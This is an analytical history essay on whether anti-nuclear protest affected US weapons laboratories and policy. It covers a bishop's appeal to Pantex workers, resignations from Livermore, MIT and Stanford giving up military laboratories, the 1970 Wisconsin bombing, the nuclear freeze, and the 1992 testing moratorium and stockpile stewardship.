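Gusterson remembers that the laboratory as an institution was also on the defensive when he arrived in 1987, after the mass arrests, a national campaign to freeze the arms race and a Soviet halt to testing. The employees, though, were divided over whether they could do without nuclear tests. Older scientists thought they had to explode bombs to be sure the weapons worked, while younger ones were readier to rely partly on simulation. Even Ray Kidder, the one employee who publicly dissented in the 1980s, argued about how to keep old weapons reliable. Gusterson told MIT News in 1996 that the scientists' greatest fear was that they would disappear as a community.

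### A bishop asks workers to resign

The most direct test of whether a moral appeal could persuade weapons workers to leave was at Pantex. In August 1981 President Ronald Reagan decided to build the neutron bomb, a warhead that releases more radiation and does less damage to buildings. Leroy Matthiesen, the Catholic bishop of Amarillo, responded with a statement against the arms race. In one sentence, he urged people who made and stockpiled nuclear bombs to consider what they were doing, "to resign from such activities, and to seek employment in peaceful pursuits". The Texas Observer's *Amarillo Bishop Says 'Resign'* (1981), which printed the full text, put Pantex's workforce at about 2,400.

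Matthiesen was a much more promising messenger than out-of-town protesters. He came from Texas and had spent ten years as pastor of a church near the plant's entrance. He had also refused to join six religious protesters who climbed the outer fence, because he thought such tactics provoked a violent reaction. But he told The Texas Observer that he would feel bound to tell a Catholic working in an abortion clinic that the job was incompatible with the faith, and that he saw no difference between that work and making bombs. He granted that the argument from deterrence had some validity.

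Only one worker, about 0.04% of the workforce, resigned, according to the article on the Panhandle. Some people accused the bishop of being a Russian spy. A year later, Pantex was the region's largest industrial employer, with 2,500 workers and a $90 million budget, when national unemployment was close to 10% (Holley, *How Much Is Enough?*, 1982). Local people were also proud of the plant. By 1991, a reporter who talked to its neighbours found that the appeal was "pretty much history" (Los Angeles Times, *Plan to Expand Nuclear Arms Plant Divides Texas City*, 1991).

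The result is a little less damning than it looks. As a Catholic bishop, Matthiesen had no authority over most of the workforce, because the Panhandle is largely evangelical Protestant, and nobody reported how many of the 2,400 workers were Catholic. People may also have left quietly later, or turned down a job at the plant, because of what he had said. Matthiesen thought he had largely succeeded, because he had wanted to make people notice something they had learned to live with.

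Still, the workers were deeply loyal. At a public meeting in 2000, Pantex employees described cancers and birth defects that they blamed on radioactive materials at the plant, and some accused their supervisors of playing down the danger. One woman said the plant had tried to fire her after she fell ill, but she was still proud of having helped keep the peace. She called herself and her colleagues "sacrificial lambs" and hoped the country would remember those who had died.

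### The people who left

Scientists at Livermore had more choices than assembly workers in Amarillo, but leaving was hard for them too. Much of their work was secret, so they might not be able to show the best of it to a new employer. Gusterson told MIT News that the scientists had "mortgaged their careers to American national defense".

Isaac Trotts joined the Livermore laboratory in October 2000, on a salary of $85,000, to write software for viewing simulated explosions of nuclear warheads. This was part of stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains American nuclear weapons without test explosions. Perlman (2001), in *Engineer Quits, Blasts Livermore Lab*, reported that Trotts had felt uneasy about the job but took it because he thought he would be making the weapons safer, for example by preventing accidental explosions. Trotts said recruiters had assured him that the laboratory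 was not developing new weapons.

Trotts searched the web for information about the programme and found the sites of antinuclear groups. Much of what he learned came from government documents that Tri-Valley CAREs had obtained. In February 2001 he found a State Department report crediting his programme's computer models with helping to turn an existing bomb, the B61, into one that could penetrate the ground before exploding. He resigned two days later, Glenn Roberts Jr. reported in the Tri-Valley Herald. In March Trotts, who was 25, announced his decision at the laboratory's visitors' centre, where protesters had once needed a lawsuit to display their leaflets. That month he also published an open letter asking his former colleagues to quit.

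The laboratory denied deceiving him. Its spokesman said that everyone knew the programme included modifications to existing weapons, that Los Alamos had carried out the one in question, and that Trotts did not yet have a security clearance. His lack of clearance fits Gusterson's account of how recruits become comfortable with the work, since Trotts left before he had gone through most of that process. The document the activists used to reach him also mattered, because it gave him new information, which a stranger's opinion that nuclear weapons are wrong would not have done. He had accepted the job on the understanding that it involved one kind of work, and the activists helped him find evidence that it involved another.

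Others left after longer careers. Donald King, a laboratory administrator, quit and joined the antinuclear movement. The man who had been terrified by an explosion also gave up weapons work. Andreas Toupadakis, a scientist who had left Livermore about a year before Trotts, supported him at the press conference and urged people to find jobs that would lift humanity up. Their reasons differed enough that it is hard to credit protest with all of these departures.

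In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2019), Marylia Kelley of Tri-Valley CAREs said that the group had lost some of its best members when scientists left the Livermore laboratory for reasons of conscience. Its founders in 1983 included a retired Livermore employee and a computer scientist from Sandia, another weapons laboratory. Livermore scientists have advised the group informally ever since, explaining technical questions and suggesting what it should ask. One man brought unclassified pictures of nuclear tests to a meeting. He did not share the group's goal of a world without nuclear weapons, but he was convinced that someone outside needed to watch the laboratory.

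Counting resignations leaves out people like him, who may have helped the campaign more than those who quit. An employee who leaves can speak freely but no longer sees what the laboratory is doing. Staying could be risky, though. Kelley said that one scientist moved to a university after the laboratory discovered that his wife belonged to the group and his boss took him into the hall and told him he would never advance. The laboratory's spokeswoman said that it was unaware of any such incident and that employees were free to express their views.

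Even a complete list of resignations would be hard to interpret. Someone who left over a moral objection might have given family or money as the reason, and an antinuclear group has an incentive to publicise the cases that suit it. More importantly, the physicists most troubled by the protests may never have applied. If blockades and newspaper stories put off even a few good graduates each year, that could have mattered more to the laboratory than the departure of a junior programmer. The testimony comes almost entirely from people who took the job, so it can't show how many others decided against it.

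### Did the scientists avoid the moral question?

Debra Rosenthal, who wrote about weapons scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, was much less sympathetic to them than Gusterson was. He quotes her in *Nuclear Rites* as saying that the ethics of their work was "never a topic of conversation", and that they fell back on platitudes such as "we are the good guys". King thought that most of his former colleagues had taken the job, as he had, because they needed work and the pay was good, and that they had never thought much about whether it was moral.

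Gusterson's interviews suggest an explanation for the silence that Rosenthal noticed. Scientists repeatedly told him he was lucky to have found someone who thought about the ethics of the work, because the others didn't. Gusterson concluded that many of them did think about it, but that the laboratory gave them nowhere to do so together. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people share an attitude but each assumes the others don't. King's remark may be an example, since he too was guessing at what his colleagues thought. However, the scientists Gusterson interviewed may have overstated how much they thought about ethics, since few people would tell an anthropologist that they had never considered whether it was right to design weapons that could kill millions.

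So Rosenthal could be right about the scientists' conversations and Gusterson about their private thoughts. Those thoughts varied in quality. The comparison with napalm is a real argument, although it fails if deterrence ever fails. Other things the scientists told Gusterson are closer to Rosenthal's description. Most effectively said that they were the good guys, because they felt strongly that Western countries were mature and rational enough to have nuclear weapons and that countries such as Iran and North Korea were not.

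MIT Technology Review's reviewer thought Gusterson had been too easy on the scientists. He admired the book's empathy but complained that Gusterson treats weapons designers and activists as holding "competing regimes of truth", a phrase from the philosopher Michel Foucault, without ever asking which of them is right. Gusterson was more forthcoming in his later talk, where he described the scientists' confidence that nobody would ever launch the missiles as a "faith" and ended by asking the audience whether they shared it.

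The interviews also can't show whether the scientists took the job because they already believed in deterrence or came to believe in it through the job. Gusterson's account of life at the laboratory suggests that the job did much to shape their belief. But he met nearly all of them after they had become weapons scientists, when their memories of why they had joined may already have changed to fit what they now believed.

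## Did weapons research stop when universities gave up their laboratories?

Activists who could not persuade scientists to leave a weapons laboratory could still pressure the university that ran it. MIT and Stanford gave up laboratories after protests in 1969, while the University of California kept Livermore despite years of campaigning. Weapons research continued at all three laboratories, though giving them up did change MIT and Stanford.

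### The research stoppage at MIT

The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, which Charles Stark Draper founded in the 1930s, designed guidance systems that steer a missile or spacecraft by measuring its own motion. At the height of the Apollo moon programme it had more than 2,000 employees, about half of them working for NASA. It also designed the guidance for Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile that could carry several nuclear warheads. MIT's *In the Public Interest* (2002) records that the university considered loosening or cutting its ties to its military laboratories in 1956 and 1963, but changed nothing either time.

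The campaign against the laboratory grew out of a dinner where some physics graduate students wondered what would happen if scientists refused to work until the Vietnam War ended. They settled on stopping research for one day, according to the introduction to *March 4*, which Allen edited in 1970. MIT's provost, Jerome Wiesner, doubted that one day would achieve much. The introduction also acknowledges that a halt to basic research might embarrass a government but has "little economic force", because the industries that supply a war would carry on.

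The students recruited professors, partly for their prestige, but many of the professors were reluctant to put MIT at risk even symbolically. In the end, the students' Science Action Coordinating Committee shared the day of the strike, 4 March 1969, with the Union of Concerned Scientists, which the professors formed. A book review collected by the history website Bunk argues that the professors weakened the strike by getting the administration to endorse a day of reflection. That may be so, but the students soon moved on to a more specific target.

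On 15 April they planned to march to the Instrumentation Laboratory. Draper and a colleague met them and invited a group to lunch, and the march turned into an open-air discussion. This account comes from the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin's *University and Military Research* (reissued in 2019), as quoted in the laboratory's anniversary history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998). A few days later the student committee asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, to suspend all weapons research.

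### Trying to change the laboratory from within

Johnson refused and instead appointed a panel led by William Pounds, dean of MIT's management school. It included students, professors and staff from the Instrumentation Laboratory and from Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's other large military laboratory. Draper called the panel's investigation an "inquisition".

The panel advised MIT to keep both laboratories but to give them more civilian work, reduce secrecy, involve more students and set up a standing committee to review projects. Morgan and colleagues note that many of the student activists also wanted to redirect the laboratories rather than separate them from MIT. Their history naturally favours the laboratory, because Hoag had represented it on the panel and O'Connor later helped to plan the separation. But their account of the activists' aims does not obviously flatter the laboratory, and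 it means that many protesters had not asked for the eventual separation.

Panel members found it hard to agree on what counted as military work. According to Time's *Universities*, they all thought Poseidon improper for a university laboratory because it was past basic research. They disagreed about vertical-takeoff aircraft. Most members thought these could speed up travel between cities, but the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that governments would use them mainly to put down insurgencies.

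In October 1969 MIT's governing board barred new work on weapons systems intended for operational use but still allowed research on technology with defence applications. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that Johnson told the faculty the laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance would not be renewed. Draper retired as director that month, though he told The New York Times that he had been fired.

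The more radical students did not believe that MIT meant to convert the laboratories. *M.I.T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (Sternhell, 1969) reported that the November Action Coalition had obtained a private memo about a $1 million Ford Foundation grant for conversion, and that the coalition called the plan "nothing but a fraud". The memo's author, the laboratory's new director Charles Miller, said this interpretation was "totally wrong". The two laboratories brought in about $120 million a year, according to The Boston Globe (1971), so the grant came to less than 1% of one year's income.

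In early November activists blocked the way to Johnson's office and tried to close the Instrumentation Laboratory. Police cleared the streets, and the laboratory was open by 9:45 a.m.

The standing committee had more effect on the work. The chemist John Sheehan led it, and people nicknamed it the "Morals Committee" because it reviewed every research proposal from both laboratories. The Instrumentation Laboratory was preparing to design the guidance system for Trident I, the navy's next submarine missile, and considered the job essential to its future. MIT held up the proposal because it doubted the work met the new rule.

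On 20 May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln could operate within the rule but that the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper, could not. MIT would give it up, which The Boston Globe estimated would cost $5 million a year in lost overhead payments. The attempt to change the laboratory from within had lasted about seven months. The protests probably forced the decision, since two earlier reviews had ended with no change, although the war had also led people who never marched to oppose military research.

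### What happened to the missile work

Draper Laboratory became an independent non-profit corporation on 1 July 1973 and kept all its government contracts. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, helped to arrange this and later joined Draper's board. The laboratory was still a division of MIT in 1971, when the navy gave it overall responsibility for the guidance of a new nuclear missile, Trident I. Johnson had announced a year earlier that MIT could not be responsible for such work.

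The navy deployed Trident I in 1979 and its successor, Trident II, in 1990, both with Draper guidance. The air force also chose a Draper design for the MX, a land-based missile that could carry up to ten warheads. The laboratory said independence made its work easier, because managers no longer needed MIT's approval and could charge fees on contracts to build up reserves. The laboratory grew through the 1970s and opened a second large building in 1984.

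The end of the cold war hurt Draper much more. As defence spending fell, the number of full-time employees dropped from slightly over 2,000 in 1988 to 1,104 in 1995, a cut of about 45%. Staffing later partly recovered, and an undated profile, the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Draper Lab, Massachusetts*, puts it at around 1,400. The campaign group NuclearBan.US lists Draper as the prime contractor for Trident guidance through 2040. In the laboratory's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023), its chief executive still describes national security as its mission.

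Protests against the laboratory continued after it left MIT. A group called Ailanthus picketed it every Monday, and in 1983 activists put a measure on the ballot to make Cambridge a nuclear-free zone. The laboratory ran a professional campaign against the measure with money from around the country, and voters rejected it by 60% to 40%.

### Stanford sells its research institute

Stanford gave up the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) at about the same time as it gave up secret military research on campus, most of which was in electronics. The university had founded SRI in 1946 to do contract research for industry, but the institute lost money until it turned to military work. By 1965 the armed forces provided about 64% of its revenue, according to *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993).

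On 9 April 1969 students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where most of the secret work took place, and stayed for nine days. They opened a child care centre and a bookshop, and used the laboratory's print shop to publish what they had learned about its research. On 24 April the academic senate passed rules that effectively banned classified research from campus.

About $2 million in contracts no longer qualified. Over the following months, one of the electronics laboratories closed, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI, a couple of miles away, with $800,000 in contracts. Six others started their own businesses. If all the transferred work was classified, roughly 40% of the banned research moved to SRI. It is less clear what happened to the rest, and some of it may have ended.

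The ban also did not cover unclassified military research. Graduate students who examined the university's records found about a hundred Defense Department contracts. The army's chief scientist told them that "basic research, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder." Professors described many of the contracts as fundamental science, while the military described them as much more practical.

Deciding what to do with SRI was harder. Most of a student-faculty committee wanted to sell it to itself, with a binding promise not to work on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency or other "morally offensive" research. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control and change what SRI did. The university had the formal power to do this because, as Bauer and Cleaver pointed out, its trustees elected SRI's directors every year and could dissolve the institute. But SRI's employees had little sympathy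 for restrictions, and many wanted to leave the university altogether.

In May the trustees decided to sell SRI without restrictions, saying only that they hoped it would do more socially useful work. Students barricaded roads near an SRI annex, and police drove them back with clubs and tear gas. Under the final terms, SRI would pay Stanford 1% of its operating revenue until it had paid $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, that would take about 43 years. The students had wanted Stanford to control the institute, but by 1980 SRI's board chose its own members, according to *Planning for research freedom at SRI* (Cook, 1980), so Stanford had no vote on its directors.

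### What a university gives up

Chomsky told students at Columbia University in May 1968 that forcing a military research institute off campus would achieve nothing, according to a report of his talk reproduced in *Campus best place to keep an eye on the military* (Knight, 2016). He thought the job was to change the minds of the people who did war research. He made a similar argument during the unrest at MIT, which dismayed radical students.

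Events at MIT partly support Chomsky's view. Time reported that administrators had virtually no control over the special laboratories' work before the protests. Once they began to review that work, they were able to delay the Trident proposal, but they lost that power over Draper's laboratory when MIT gave it up. However, the navy wanted the missile and could have hired another contractor, so a veto at MIT might have moved the work elsewhere, as the separation did.

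A university may do little with such power, as the University of California's case shows. In October 1976 more than a hundred people signed a letter from the labs conversion campaign asking the regents, who govern the university, to open their review of the laboratory contracts to the public. The campaign at first hoped that the university would help with conversion. Its members told Science for the People that the university instead resisted debate, withheld unclassified information and let laboratory officials lobby for new weapons. They concluded that the university mostly gave the arms race a "mantle of legitimacy", and they also demanded that it cut its ties to the laboratories.

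Governor Jerry Brown gave the campaigners weak support and could not win over the regents. In late 1980 he proposed stricter oversight, but the university's president, David Saxon, and most of the regents weakened the proposal. Six campaigners held a sit-in at Saxon's office and were tried for trespass. Saxon testified for two hours, and the jury acquitted all six. One juror later joined the campaign, but the university kept the contracts.

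The University of California's oversight of Livermore did not get much better. Hardman (2016), in *UC Berkeley*, describes how Roy Woodruff, who directed the laboratory's weapons programmes, tried in the 1980s to correct Edward Teller's exaggerated claims for a proposed X-ray laser. Woodruff ended up in a menial job in a "windowless cubbyhole" and eventually left for Los Alamos. When a congressional subcommittee investigated in 1989, its chairman accused the university of obstruction because university lawyers had interviewed potential witnesses first.

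Still, the tie helped critics somewhat. About a dozen Berkeley professors kept their colleagues informed about the affair and used a California public records law to obtain documents showing that Livermore officials had seen a draft of a federal report on the laser before publication. Documents would have been harder to get from an independent corporation. University oversight therefore depends heavily on whether the university's leaders want to exercise it, but outsiders can get information through even a reluctant university.

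### Did divestment withdraw legitimacy and students?

A supporter of divestment could reply that nobody expected it to stop the missiles, but that a university can deprive a weapons laboratory of prestige and a supply of bright students by leaving.

When the Draper Laboratory became independent of MIT, the two institutions agreed that graduate students could still do their thesis research there, and 725 MIT students completed degrees this way over the next 25 years. In 1979 more than 300 MIT students worked, studied or did research at the laboratory, and a third of its directors had ties to MIT, according to Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*. The MIT catalogue described the laboratory's work to students as "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles", while the laboratory's own annual report listed Trident and cruise missiles.

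Loss of legitimacy is harder to gauge. During the 1983 referendum the laboratory was dismayed to find that many people in Cambridge were indifferent or hostile to it, which suggests years of protest had hurt its local reputation. But MIT's president publicly opposed the measure, and there is no sign that the navy or air force cared whether the laboratory belonged to a university. In 2002 an MIT faculty committee recommended closer ties with Draper, partly so that professors could do secret work there.

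The committee suggested this because MIT had kept such work off its campus, where it had approved no classified research since at least 1975. The committee also recommended that no student should need a security clearance to write a thesis. By contrast, about a third of students at Stanford's electronics laboratories held clearances in 1966. Divestment and the new secrecy rules therefore did a good deal for people who objected to secret military research at universities, but very little for people who wanted fewer weapons.

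### The bombing in Wisconsin

A few opponents of the war tried to destroy military research instead. At 3:42 a.m. on 24 August 1970, four young men blew up a van full of explosives outside Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which housed the Army Mathematics Research Center. They had hoped the building would be empty. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist with three young children, whose research had nothing to do with the centre, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society. It injured four other people.

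The bomb largely missed the army centre and wrecked the physics laboratories instead, according to *The Blast That Changed Everything* (2020), On Wisconsin's collection of alumni memories. One former student recalled a professor showing his class the remains of a low-temperature laboratory, where the largest piece of debris was the size of a basketball.

Nearly 1,000 faculty members signed a statement condemning violence and intimidation. Enrolment fell by 3.3%. Many alumni remembered a silent, frightened campus that autumn, and one said the anti-war movement had lost the moral high ground because of the bombing. Another disagreed, recalling that more people protested in Madison in 1972 than against the invasion of Cambodia in the spring before the bombing. One woman said the bombing had led her to join the movement.

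These memories date from half a century later, and the people who sent them in may not be typical. The Wisconsin Historical Society says that Fassnacht's death abruptly ended violence by protesters and police. The bombing probably did turn many students in Madison against violent tactics, but it is less clear that it caused the movement's eventual decline. Protest also dwindled at Stanford, where nobody had set off a fatal bomb, and by 1973 the government had suspended the draft and withdrawn its troops from Vietnam.

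## Did anti-nuclear protest change weapons policy?

Anti-nuclear protest probably helped end American nuclear test explosions, the last of which took place in 1992. But the laboratories accepted the end of testing in return for money and new machines, and the government now spends more on nuclear weapons work than it did during the cold war. Most of the protest that influenced policy took place far from the laboratories.

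### The freeze

In the late 1970s several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons unilaterally. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that they should ask the Soviet Union to stop too. If they did, she recalled saying, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you" (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*). In April 1980 she published a proposal for both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Because this would leave the two countries roughly equal, opponents could not easily dismiss it as one-sided disarmament. Voters could also understand it without knowing anything about warheads.

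The organisers of the freeze campaign worked hard to look respectable. They turned down offers from East Coast peace groups to host the campaign and set up their headquarters in St Louis. In June 1982 nearly a million people marched for the freeze in New York, and the proposal did well in polls and local referendums.

The freeze itself never happened. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but members had added so many qualifications that it did nothing to slow the nuclear build-up, according to Cortright's *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022). The Senate rejected a similar resolution. President Reagan won re-election in 1984 and never negotiated a freeze.

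The campaign did worry the White House, though. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, led a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies to oppose it. In an interview with Wittner, reported in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, he recalled telling the officials and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. In April 1982 Reagan began telling the public that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and the next month his administration agreed to open talks on long-range missiles. McFarlane explained that the administration needed Congress to pay for new weapons, and that Congress wanted a serious arms control policy first. Even so, Congress funded only 50 of the 200 MX missiles Reagan asked for.

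McFarlane had tried to defeat the movement, so he had no reason to exaggerate its influence. He was looking back from 1999, but the historian Henry Maar has since found the same worry in White House memos from the time, as Cortright noted in his review of Maar's book.

### A test ban as the next best thing

After 1984, activists concentrated on stopping nuclear tests. Only a president could negotiate a freeze with the Soviet Union, but Congress could end American tests by refusing to fund them.

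Gusterson wrote in his Institute for Advanced Study essay that no other arms control measure could have hurt Livermore as much as ending nuclear tests, because the lab's work revolved around them. Managers warned that without tests, the designers' expertise could begin to fade in as little as three to five years, as they said it had during the testing pause from 1958 to 1961.

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gave the campaign an opening by stopping Soviet tests and challenging the United States to do the same. In three months, two American groups collected more than a million signatures for a joint halt, according to *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025). In 1986 activists formed the American Peace Test to organise civil disobedience at the Nevada Test Site, and thousands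 of people travelled there. That year the House voted by 234 to 155 to stop paying for tests above one kiloton, roughly a fifteenth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

The House approved similar measures in 1987 and 1988, but the Senate would not agree to them. Reagan also refused to join the Soviet moratorium, and after eighteen months Gorbachev gave in to his military and resumed testing.

### Ray Kidder's report

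The laboratories argued that they had to explode a weapon occasionally to be sure that ageing ones would work. Outsiders found this hard to dispute because much of the evidence was secret. In March 1987 six members of Congress therefore asked Livermore's director to let Ray Kidder, a veteran weapons designer there, study the question. They included Edward Markey, who had sponsored the 1986 House measure, and Edward Kennedy, who had introduced the freeze resolution in the Senate.

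Kidder concluded that experienced designers could keep the stockpile reliable without tests by replacing old weapons with new copies. The director let him do the study but had senior managers write their own. In that second study, *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) said that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. They also argued that nobody can make an exact copy of an old weapon, because suppliers close, materials change and written specifications always leave something out. One rebuilt warhead for the Poseidon missile had produced a smaller explosion than its designers predicted, and they could not explain why.

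The Poseidon case was a good argument against Kidder. The one-third figure was weaker, since Miller and colleagues acknowledged that engineers had fixed most problems in the stockpile without a nuclear test. They credited the judgement designers had gained from earlier tests. That may have been true, but it let them count even repairs made without testing as evidence for testing.

Gusterson, who was living in Livermore at the time, thought the laboratories won the debate in the late 1980s. But supporters of a test ban now had an expert, Kidder, who had seen the secret evidence. He wrote two more reports for Congress in 1991.

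### The moratorium of 1992

Protest had a more direct effect in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union carried out most of its tests. In February 1989 radioactive gas escaped from an underground test at the Semipalatinsk site, and public anger forced the site to close, according to *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019). The Soviet military moved its tests to an Arctic island but carried out only one there, in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev declared another moratorium, which Boris Yeltsin continued in Russia.

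The Kazakh protesters had two advantages over those at Livermore. The explosions took place near people's homes, and the Soviet government was losing control of the country.

Representative Mike Kopetski of Oregon, who had taken part in the Nevada protests, helped lead a new attempt to stop American nuclear tests. In June 1992 the House voted 237 to 167 for a one-year halt. The Senate then voted 68 to 26 for a different version, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. That version would stop tests for nine months, allow up to fifteen over the next three years, and ban them after September 1996 unless another country tested.

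President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure, so its sponsors attached it to a spending bill that included money for the superconducting super collider, a huge physics project in Texas, which Bush needed to win in that year's election. The measure had a veto-proof majority only in the Senate, although Cortright wrote that it had one in Congress as a whole. The House passed the final bill by 224 to 151, 26 votes short of two-thirds. The collider therefore probably did affect Bush's decision, as a senior Republican said in the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*. Bush signed the bill on 2 October.

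### Hazel O'Leary's meeting

In the spring of 1993 the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, received a request to approve all fifteen tests, six each for Livermore and Los Alamos and three for Britain. O'Leary had run part of a power company and had no background in nuclear weapons. She astonished her staff by saying she wanted to learn more before she agreed. Gusterson reports that she also worried that the fifteen tests would lead to a permanent return to testing.

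On 17 and 18 May the laboratory directors and their advisers came to Washington to persuade O'Leary, bringing a full-size model of a nuclear weapon cut in half. She had also invited outside experts to argue with them, including Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who opposed the tests, and, at von Hippel's suggestion, Kidder.

Gusterson describes the independent physicists as supporters of a test ban, but von Hippel remembers a more divided group. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, wanted testing to continue. The physicist Sidney Drell thought the tests were politically necessary because the Senate was unlikely to approve a test ban treaty that the laboratory directors opposed.

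The wording of the 1992 law made the tests hard to defend. A safety test had to involve adding a specific safety feature to an existing weapon. The only new feature the laboratories proposed was an explosive for submarine missile warheads that was less likely to go off in an accident, and the navy had already refused it. For a reliability test, the president had to certify that the test was vital to national security, but the laboratories did not seem to have a specific worry about any weapon.

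Gusterson interviewed ten people who were there, and all agreed the meeting went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director said the laboratories could manage without tests if they received the same resources for not testing. Von Hippel remembers that this was Al Narath of Sandia. Sandia designed the electronics in nuclear weapons, so it had less to lose from a test ban than Livermore did.

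Von Hippel was told that the secretaries of defence and state still wanted tests, but President Clinton sided with O'Leary. On 3 July Clinton extended the moratorium, saying that American tests would encourage other countries to resume their own.

### What the laboratories received

Stockpile stewardship, the programme of simulations and experiments that Isaac Trotts later joined at Livermore, replaced testing. The White House guaranteed the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year, and each director named the equipment the laboratory would need to support a test ban treaty. Gusterson puts the stewardship budget at $4.5 billion a year at first and more than $8 billion by about 2015.

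Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion building in which 192 lasers compress tiny pellets of hydrogen until the atoms fuse. Los Alamos got a machine for studying how the core of a weapon implodes, and the laboratories bought some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. They could also continue underground experiments with plutonium in Nevada, as long as these stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

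Livermore's managers had wanted some of this equipment for years. In 1987 Miller and colleagues listed a fusion facility and better computers among the things that would help if Congress restricted testing, although they insisted nothing could fully replace tests. Within a decade the laboratory went from calling tests essential to saying it could do without them, a reversal Gusterson found remarkably agile.

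Stewardship may also have saved Livermore as a weapons laboratory. After the cold war, the country seemed to need only one laboratory designing nuclear explosives, not two, and in February 1995 an advisory panel recommended moving Livermore's share of the work to Los Alamos, according to Physics Today's *Clinton Directive Gives Nuclear Labs New Lease on Life as Stockpile Stewards*. That September Clinton decided to keep all three weapons laboratories, saying they were essential to confidence in the stockpile (AIP 1995). Von Hippel calls the National Ignition Facility a "lifeline" for Livermore. Activists had blockaded Livermore and spent years demanding a test ban, and the ban gave the government a reason to keep the laboratory.

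Kidder disliked the result. His argument had helped to end testing, but the government did not adopt his alternative, which was to replace old weapons with identical copies. Copying would probably have left designers with much less to do. Under stewardship, scientists change the weapons as they refurbish them, and the laboratories argue that only people trained on the new machines can judge whether the altered weapons will work.

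In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Clinton supported, by 51 votes to 48. The weapons budget kept growing, and by 2019 it was well above its Cold War level after adjusting for inflation, although the United States had far fewer operational weapons. Von Hippel thinks stewardship is only partly to blame for the increase, and he also blames poor management.

### How much credit does the movement deserve?

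The historian Lawrence Wittner argues that the anti-nuclear movement changed Reagan's policies as well as his language, and that it influenced Gorbachev. Bush explained the arms agreements of the period differently, saying in 1992 that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and won through strength.

Wittner has good evidence that officials felt under pressure, but he goes too far in saying that the freeze campaign had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. The navy deployed its Trident II missile in 1990, and a year later the White House was planning more tests. An account of the movement published by Macmillan concludes more cautiously that the campaign failed to turn its popularity into concrete policies but pushed the administration towards negotiation.

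Another objection is that officials manipulated public opinion as much as they obeyed it. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. At a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's work, a speaker named Riveles, drawing on his own experience, called this "zero option" a ploy. He said the administration expected the Soviet Union to refuse and wanted the public to accept the American missiles.

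Even if he was right, the ploy had consequences. When Gorbachev made a deal possible in 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz thought backing out would be "political dynamite", and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty. The idea for the proposal may have come from protesters. An American official told the European campaigner Mary Kaldor, with a chuckle, "we got the idea from your banners".

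In his Stanford thesis, *Domestic politics, citizen activism, and U.S. nuclear arms control policy*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf identified four ways protest can influence arms control. Activists can create electoral pressure, change the balance of opinion among politicians, supply ideas that some officials find useful, or give foreign governments an audience to appeal to. Knopf found that citizens' movements affected policy in every case he studied, including the freeze and the later test-ban campaign, but in different ways and to different degrees.

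Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium is an example of the last route, because it was partly an appeal to the Western public. Crediting Gorbachev therefore does not rule out crediting the movement. He said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, though he had an obvious reason to flatter them. Notes from a private meeting of Soviet leaders in February 1987 are better evidence, because they record him describing his new offer on missiles in Europe as a response to world public opinion. But that offer did not concern nuclear testing, so it does not show why he had stopped tests two years earlier.

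The end of the cold war clearly mattered to the 1992 moratorium. Kopetski himself said, "It's the collapse of the Soviet Union that has really forced the deciding votes." But the House had already backed limits on testing in 1986 with 60% of the vote, close to the 59% in June 1992. The measures were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the Soviet collapse changed the outcome mainly in the Senate. The test-ban campaign is a plausible reason for the existing House majority.

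Some politicians may not have needed much persuading. Senator Mark Hatfield, who co-sponsored both the freeze resolution and the 1992 moratorium, had visited Hiroshima as a young naval officer a month after the bombing. Activists probably did more to give him enough allies to win than to convince him.

### The missing link to Livermore

The evidence is weakest for the first step, that protests at laboratories led to the national campaign. Voters in western Massachusetts approved the freeze in November 1980, almost a year before activists founded the Livermore Action Group, so the blockades cannot have started the movement. The New York march, held nine days before the largest Livermore blockade, drew more than a hundred times as many people.

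Gusterson lists the mass arrests among the pressures on the laboratory, but Wittner, Cortright and von Hippel explain how nuclear testing ended without mentioning the arrests. The blockader who wrote for Waging Nonviolence claimed only a "modest contribution" to a worldwide movement, and said that the laboratory had fended off the opposition.

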